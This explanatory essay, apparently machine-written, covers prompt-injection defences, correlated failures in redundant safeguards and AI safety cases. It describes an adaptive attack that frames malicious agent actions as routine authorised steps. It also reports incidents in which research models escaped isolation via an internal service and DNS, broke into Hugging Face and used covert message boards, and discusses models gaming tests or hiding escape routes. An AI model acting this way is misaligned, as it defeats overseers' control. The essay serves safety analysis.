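These omissions can exist even if the interpreter has no faults. The specification premise fails because users want protection from all the effects of an injection, while the design guarantees only that certain actions follow the rules. Some useful tasks also conflict with the design. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, the untrusted text has to influence what the agent does.

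*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) extends the question to groups of agents, where malicious text stored in a database can pass from one agent to another. It still finds CaMeL much more secure on AgentDojo than defences that mark outside text or repeat the user's request.

### Have these designs faced an adaptive attacker?

By June 2026, nobody had run a strong, independent set of adaptive attacks across CaMeL and similar systems. Narisetty and colleagues warned that month that designers had tested these systems only on static benchmarks, as had happened with the twelve defences before Nasr and colleagues broke them. The word "only" is too strong, because Narisetty's paper itself mentions that the designers of Progent, a similar system, had tried adaptive attacks on it, and that other researchers had tested both CaMeL and Progent on harder, changing tasks.

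Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small test of Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary software applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can relax them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model by describing the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the table shows the attacker's average success rate over three runs.

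| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messages) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace figures don't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. With those figures excluded, the average attack success rate fell from about 39% to 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the adaptive one. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the standard one, though its success rate was still low. The difference is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3 points), although Narisetty and colleagues describe it as within one standard deviation.

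Progent also made the agent less useful on the Slack tasks, where the share of assigned tasks it completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. Part of the drop in successful attacks may therefore have occurred because the agent did less overall. The banking result is more convincing because, under the standard attack, the agent completed 31.9% of its tasks both with and without Progent. With Progent, each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

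This is better evidence than another static test, but Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of the same type, interpret it cautiously. They tried one hand-written attack on one weak model, using eight user tasks per application. The attack may have been poor, since making the malicious request sound routine probably also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They did not try an optimised attack with full access to the model.

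They also did not try to do harm using only actions that the rules allow. If an agent has permission to pay invoices, for example, an attacker could send it an invoice with the wrong bank account number. A rule that checks only whether the agent may make payments would allow this payment.

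## Do several safeguards fail independently?

Any single safeguard can miss something, so designers often put a second one behind it. Suppose each misses one dangerous case in 100. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss only one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). The structural argument is that safeguards built separately will fail independently, so their failure rates can be multiplied.

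The arithmetic is correct, but building safeguards separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and each safeguard misses 10% of the hard cases and none of the rest. Each still misses 1% of all cases. But 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the hard cases get past both. That is one in 1,000 of all cases, ten times what the argument predicts. An attacker who sent only hard cases would get one in 100 past both.

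Redundancy works well against hardware wear because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment. Running two copies of a faulty program doesn't help, since both contain the same fault. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write N programs from one specification, and a voter selects the majority answer.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs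 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If failures are independent, the probability of this on any one test is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. The programs' individual failure rates imply about 127 such tests in a million, so the real number was ten times too high. The test statistic was

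z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the observed number of joint failures and n the number of tests. It came to 100.51, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Larger coincidences were further still from the prediction. Three or more programs should have failed together about once in two million tests, but they did so 704 times in one million.

Copying between classmates can't explain the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, because each one involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first program also failed.

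### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the result. They said that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and tested too little, that the problem was too small, and that experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the UCLA experiments had tested independence. The UCLA specification was longer than theirs partly because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which left the versions less room to differ. Their best evidence was a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000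 tests. One of the critics took part in it, and its method was close to the one the critics recommended. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. If two programs give different wrong answers, a voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Which view is right depends on the application. Swedish railways used pairs of programs to control signals, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed, so only matching errors were dangerous. Flight controls that have to keep working have no equivalent safe state to switch to.

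Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They also conceded that all these experiments had used students, although they saw no reason to expect professionals' mistakes to coincide less often.

### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why this happens. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two programs come from this population at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

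P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure rate. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. In the opening example, θ is 0.1 for a tenth of cases and 0 for the rest. That makes p² 0.0001 and the variance 0.0009, which add up to the one in 1,000 found earlier.

Separate development doesn't make failures independent, even in an idealised model where the teams share nothing. Better programming doesn't necessarily make them independent either, because a good program may fail only on a few unusual inputs that are also hard for the other teams to handle.

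Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of voting using a hypothetical but plausible distribution of input difficulty, in which a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would lower that rate by a factor of more than 100,000. When difficulty varies, the factor is about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five. Voting increases the chance of failure on inputs where most possible programs fail. If 60% of them fail on an input, a vote of three fails on it 65% of the time, and adding more programs moves the failure rate towards 100%.

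These are averages over all the programs that people might write, so a particular pair can do better. Designers can also deliberately develop each version by a different method, and Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Their model replaces the variance with the covariance between an input's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and joint failures are rarer than independence predicts.

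### What redundancy still gains

Redundancy can still be useful when failures aren't independent. In their reply, Knight and Leveson compared the average failure rates of single programs with those of three-program systems.

| Experiment | Single program | Three programs voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 18 times |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
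| Kelly (UCLA) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |

Kelly used only 100 test inputs and may have picked difficult ones. If the programs in Knight and Leveson's own experiment had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 640-fold. An 18-fold improvement is still large, but it is an average, and six of the single programs had no failures. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that hardly anyone had checked whether spending the same money on better testing or formal verification would achieve more.

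Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that Airbus flight controls that used diverse software had apparently never had a critical failure, despite enormous numbers of flying hours. Without a comparable fleet that lacked this diversity, it is hard to tell how much redundancy contributed to this record.

For the most demanding uses, tests can't settle whether safeguards fail independently. US aviation rules are usually taken to allow critical systems at most one failure per billion hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level, and that the other arguments for it are too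 weak to justify it either.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with this approach again. Developers also use one model to check another's answers. Both work best if the models make different mistakes.

Safeguards that use different language models may not fail independently, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same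 company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. The study compared models from different developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it, because when the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly count as sharing a mistake. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

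One newer result points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave models deviation scores on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best, Claude and Gemini, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. With so few tasks, though, the true correlation for the best pair could be as high as about 0.36.

Even a low correlation matters when errors are rare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

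P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the opening example, ρ is only 0.09, yet joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with downloadable weights judge whether claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the internal states it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models made so many errors that about half of the overlap would have occurred even if their errors were independent. For two safeguards that each miss 1% of cases, the same drop in ρ would remove about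 a quarter of joint failures, but joint failures would still be 27 times as common as if the safeguards failed independently.

With three or more models, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to work out how often all of them fail together. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and three models each fail on two of them. If the models fail on cases 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 respectively, every pair fails together a quarter of the time, and so do all three. If they instead fail on 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, every pair still fails together a quarter of the time, but all three never do.

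Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same question. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths questions (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Including weaker models in the vote probably also lowered its accuracy.

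Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, it found almost no correlation between separate answers (−0.010 to 0.032). Averaging many answers therefore removes random error but leaves the error they share. This resembles the Eckhardt-Lee model, in which programs fail independently on any given input but not across inputs.

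Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But if two sensible forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 points in the same direction.

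### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified, although the two numbers multiplied aren't both failure rates. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems, or channels, that can each shut down the reactor alone. Channel A runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, but it only had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Channel B is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

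Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Demands that are hard for both channels can correlate their failures, but they can't correlate A's failure with B's imperfection, because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a particular demand.

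The condition is that p_A and p_B are known, and in practice people have to estimate them. Their doubts about the two channels may be connected, for instance because both teams could have misunderstood the same safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assume that any such fault makes the whole system fail. The limit becomes

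C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the case without a common fault. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. If P_A is one in 1,000 and P_B is one in 100, the limit is about two in 100,000, and no improvement to either channel can bring it below one.

A formal proof can support a low P_B if its specification is right. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but too rarely to matter in practice. Letting either channel shut the system down can cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

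Designers can't use this result for a pair of language models, because nobody can plausibly argue that either model never fails. They have to measure how often both models fail on the same case.

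## How much weight should a structural argument carry in a safety case?

Littlewood and Rushby's limit for the nuclear reactor depended on how confident the assessors were that channel B had no faults. The same doubt applies to every structural argument, because the argument itself may be wrong. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting, and the people who write or review one have to deal with this doubt.

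### What goes into a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says a safety case has four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

Many safety cases divide their reasoning into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two, and the arguments are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case that supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. Test results might show that the model failed certain hacking tasks, but someone still has to explain why a model that fails those tasks could not help with a new kind of attack.

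A defeater is a reason why part of the case might fail. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't send data out of its training environment, because engineers have blocked every route to the internet. The evidence is a firewall configuration and a log of failed attempts to open web pages from inside. A reviewer could raise three defeaters:

- Somebody has found an open route, so the claim is false.
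- Engineers have changed the network since they saved the configuration, so the evidence is out of date.
- The log covers only web pages, but data can also leave in other kinds of traffic. The evidence is accurate but doesn't establish the claim.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, call these rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters. In their approach, confidence in a claim should grow as people find and answer its defeaters, rather than as supporting evidence accumulates. Any unanswered defeater stays in the safety case as a doubt that somebody has to accept or act on.

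### Where structural arguments enter

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues published an influential framework for AI safety cases, with four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability arguments rest mainly on tests. Structural arguments are more common in the other three categories. For example, controls include barriers that are supposed to work whatever the model tries, and one argument for trustworthiness is that a model has to write out its reasoning where people can read it.

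*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains why structural arguments fit older machines better than AI models. A conventional safety case divides a claim about a system, such as an aircraft's controls, into claims about its parts, and supports those with design checks and proofs. This works because engineers specified the parts in advance and the same input always produces the same output. Developers of a large AI model discover many of its abilities only after training. The model may also belong to another company, which can update it without notice, so whoever wrote the safety case can't stop the system they assessed from changing. Structural arguments are easier to make about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself.

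In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards it relies on at each stage from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

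During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm. The argument for isolation is structural, because a model with no route to the internet can't do anything there. In July 2026 that argument failed because the isolation hadn't been implemented correctly. A research model in a cybersecurity evaluation found that it could write files to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software components. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used them as a message board. The model also reached the internet through the same service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

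OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems, with three barriers around each job, and began monitoring nearly all use of its frontier models. On 20 September an agent got out again in a limited way. While working on a training task that involved searching, it sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. This is the third defeater in the list above, since a test with web pages would miss DNS queries. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours.

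The remedy relied partly on another structural argument. OpenAI can now use a central system called the Control Room to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt happens in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output.

### When the argument may be wrong

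Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is only the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound)

where "|" means "given that the argument is".

Suppose a safety case claims that a system fails once in a million uses. A reviewer is 95% confident in the argument and thinks that the system would fail 10% of the time if the argument were wrong. The probability of failure on the next use is then

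0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the claimed rate from one in a million to one in a billion would make no visible difference.

The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the claimed rate at one in a million.

| Confidence in the argument | Probability of failure, if 10% when unsound | Probability of failure, if 0.1% when unsound |
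|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The claimed rate contributes much to the result only in the last cell. If an unsound argument means a 10% failure rate, the reviewer would have to be 99.999% confident in the argument to get the overall probability of failure down to two in a million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. A listener can't treat that number as the probability of disaster, because the chance of an undetected mistake in the reasoning is many orders of magnitude higher.

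When an argument puts the probability of a risk close to zero, doubt about the argument can only push the estimate up, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, such doubt makes the risk more uncertain, not higher. Allowing for error also matters much less when the claim is modest. If an argument puts the probability at 10%, the correction might change it to 10.001%.

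Although no argument is certain, the formula would not justify blocking everything, because the possibility that an argument is unsound raises the estimate only in proportion to the harm that would follow if it were wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, considers a similar objection, that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost everything. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

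Systems with unsound safety arguments fail at widely different rates. Murray's naturally trained networks had certificates that relied on the false assumption that computers don't round, yet a search refuted none of them at the standard radii. In the networks that Murray had rigged, the search refuted up to 7.9% of certificates. When the argument for defensive distillation failed, an attacker could fool the network with every image. The failure rate thus depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to make the system fail, and a reviewer may find this easier to judge than whether the argument is sound.

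### How confident should a reviewer be?

Ord and colleagues looked for base rates of serious error in published science. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about six in every 100,000. Under a statistical model, the retraction rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions undercount serious errors, because a paper can be badly flawed without anyone noticing or withdrawing it.

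Simple slips are more common. Hospital studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug doses involve a dosing error, even though lives depend on correct doses. Ord and colleagues think risk assessors are more careful, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate. At that rate, an argument with 100 independent calculations has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake. Some mistakes also survive years of heavy use. For nine years, a standard search routine in the Java programming language contained a bug that appeared only in searches of very large lists.

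The failure rates in AI look much worse. Re-tests broke most of the defences they examined, including all 13 in the largest study of image classifiers from 2020. These results probably overstate the chance that a new defence will fail, because attackers chose most of those defences expecting to break them or because each illustrated a different mistake, and they could not easily have published a failed attempt.

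The samples also mix very different arguments. Thermometer encoding rested on a plausible theory about linear behaviour, whereas randomised smoothing rests on a theorem that nobody has refuted. The least selective sample, the nine papers from one 2018 conference, excluded defences with formal proofs, so it is reasonable evidence about informal arguments of that period but no evidence about theorems. By contrast, Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle end, but this is a result for one unusually well-tested program.

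A reviewer can make the estimate less arbitrary by splitting it up. Ord and colleagues separate an argument's background theory, the model that applies the theory to the problem, and the calculations. If a mistake in the calculations doesn't depend on the other two, then

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Newton's laws are adequate for predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, although they aren't exactly true.

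The same method works for the inference, implementation and specification premises. Suppose a reviewer gives the inference premise a 90% chance of being true, the implementation premise 97% if the inference premise is true, and the specification premise 90% if both are true. The probability that all three are true is about 79%. A machine-checked proof might raise the inference premise to 99.9%, but the combined probability would rise only to 87%. Once the proof is reliable, improving it further adds less than checking the specification or the code.

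These numbers are judgements, and competent reviewers may disagree about them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested and have to come from experts. Someone who has to decide whether to release a system can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate, since doing nothing is also a choice. Checking whether the decision would change across a sensible range of estimates often helps. If releasing the system would be unacceptable even with 99% confidence in the argument, reviewers don't need to settle whether the right figure is 80% or 95%.

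A second argument can help too. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%. If the system has a 10% chance of failing when no argument is sound, adding the second argument lowers the overall probability of failure from one in 200 to about one in 4,000. Ord and colleagues recommend this, but independence is as hard to justify for arguments as for programs. For example, two proofs by different teams can rely on the same mistaken specification.

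### What tests without failures add

A system with a true failure rate of p has a probability of (1 − p)³⁰⁰ of passing 300 trials without a failure. This probability is 0.05 when p ≈ 0.01, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n failure-free trials give an upper limit of 3/n, so supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials.

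Three hundred trials can make a large difference to a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate when a structural argument also supports it, even though they are far too few to establish that rate alone. In the main example, most of the risk came from the possibility that the argument was wrong and the system failed 10% of the time. Such a system would have only about a two in 100 trillion chance of passing all 300 trials, so passing them practically rules out a failure rate that high.

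The trials can't rule out a low failure rate, but a low rate also does less harm. Let q be the system's unknown failure rate if the argument is wrong, and suppose the reviewer was 95% confident before testing. After 300 successes, the possibility that the argument is wrong adds

0.05 × q × (1 − q)³⁰⁰ / (0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − q)³⁰⁰)

to the probability that the next use fails. If q is large, (1 − q)³⁰⁰ is almost zero, and if q is tiny, the product is tiny too. The worst case is a q of about one in 300. Even then, the overall probability of failure is about one in 16,000, compared with one in 200 before the trials. (This isn't directly comparable with the 1% limit from trials alone, which is a cautious upper limit and not an average over the reviewer's doubts.)

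The structural argument and the trials are much stronger together because they cover different risks. The trials rule out frequent failure, which is the main risk if the argument is wrong. The argument gives a reason to expect that the system isn't failing at a low rate that 300 trials would probably miss.

All of this assumes that the testers drew the trials at random from the situations the system will meet in use. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random. A classifier that errs on one ordinary image in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing 300 random trials, but an attacker who finds one of the bad images can use it every time. More random trials wouldn't fix this. The testers need an adaptive attack, but its result depends on how good the attackers are, and no formula can turn that result into a 95% limit.

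Changes to the system or its surroundings are a problem even without an attacker. When the supplier of an AI model updates it, the 300 trials become evidence about an old version. The trials also become outdated if users start asking for different things, or if a developer gives the model access to email that it didn't have during testing.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to game alignment benchmarks. If a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, neither 300 successes nor three million are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

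### Guarantees or tests?

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety-critical AI systems to come with a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit. The proof would be relative to a world model that outsiders could inspect and criticise. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI. Tegmark and Omohundro went further in 2023, describing provably safe systems as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

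A structural argument can cover cases that testing misses. A proof applies to rare situations as well as common ones, and a working barrier doesn't depend on the model's intentions. For example, a barrier that blocks outgoing messages works even if the model is hiding a wish to send one.

Critics mostly attack the world model. In a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, so they give strong guarantees about the physical world only if the symbols describe it accurately. A proof that an AI system's advice won't help anyone make a dangerous virus would need a detailed model of human biology and of what people might do with the advice. Dickson doubted that anyone would soon have such a model, or the measurements needed to apply it to a particular case.

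Advocates can reply that a guarantee can cover just part of the world. A proof about software that controls an electricity grid needs only a model of the grid, which engineers already have. Engineers can also use a cautious model that allows for many possibilities, though this means forbidding some harmless actions. These approaches make guarantees realistic for narrow systems, but they don't cover the general-purpose models that worry people most.

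Proofs are becoming easier to get. OpenAI recently used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, so a shortage of mathematicians is unlikely to hold this approach back for long. Easier proofs mainly strengthen the inference premise. They don't show whether the world model is accurate or whether the specification describes what people mean by harm, and those were already the weaker parts of the argument.

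Others think investigation should come first. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would prefer to have outside researchers generate hypotheses about risk, test them in many ways and publish as much of the evidence as possible, instead of having auditors check a structured safety case. Readers could then judge the evidence for themselves and more easily tell which investigators were competent. Her example is METR's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which described METR's methods but not its prompts.

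According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence, because writing safety cases makes people reason worse. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't.

Testing alone can miss rare failures and strategic ones, as when a model recognises a test. This is less of a problem for Cotra's proposal than for an ordinary benchmark, because investigators can also examine how a company trains and monitors its models. But evidence from a few months of operation doesn't establish what a more capable model would do. Predicting that requires an argument, which people at least have to write down in a safety case.

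Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, want both, with testing as one step in an argument that starts before anyone builds the system. They complain that recent AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In their view, a full safety case would also cover earlier choices, such as changing the training data to limit what a model knows about weapons, and would continue until the developer withdraws the model. They argue that a developer must keep testing even after it has a convincing safety case.

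They also disagree with the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a more capable and less transparent system needs a more careful organisation around it. OpenAI's DNS incident supports this view, since the harm from a faulty barrier depended partly on how quickly people responded.

AI developers don't yet follow these methods consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't match established risk management, and that some may undermine it.

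### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

Safety cases have gone wrong in other industries too. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct.

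BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years before the loss. Its purpose was to find dangers like the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and the fire risk went uncorrected. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

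In terms of the formula, the authors had set P(sound) close to 1 before they examined the argument. Their reason, the Nimrod's record of safe flights, was also weaker than it looked. Safe flights are a kind of failure-free test, but those before 1982 were no evidence about fuel escaping during air-to-air refuelling, because the RAF only added the equipment for it that year, more than a decade after the Nimrod entered service.

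Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases could have the same problem if developers write them at the end, when there is pressure to release the model and little chance of changing its design. Structural arguments are especially easy to misuse this way. "The model has no route to the internet" sounds like a fact about the design, so a reviewer may not ask who last checked for one.

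Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make their authors look for dangers instead of reassurance. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers of AI systems read a risk case alongside the safety case, to see the evidence on both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

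Whether somebody has the job of finding defeaters, and enough time and access to do it, matters more than the name. OpenAI has given part of this job to teams of its own strongest models, which continually try to escape from their research environment to test the claim that its models can't. This test is adaptive, and it is demanding if the models use their full capabilities. But a model with the goal of escaping later would have a reason not to report any route it found.
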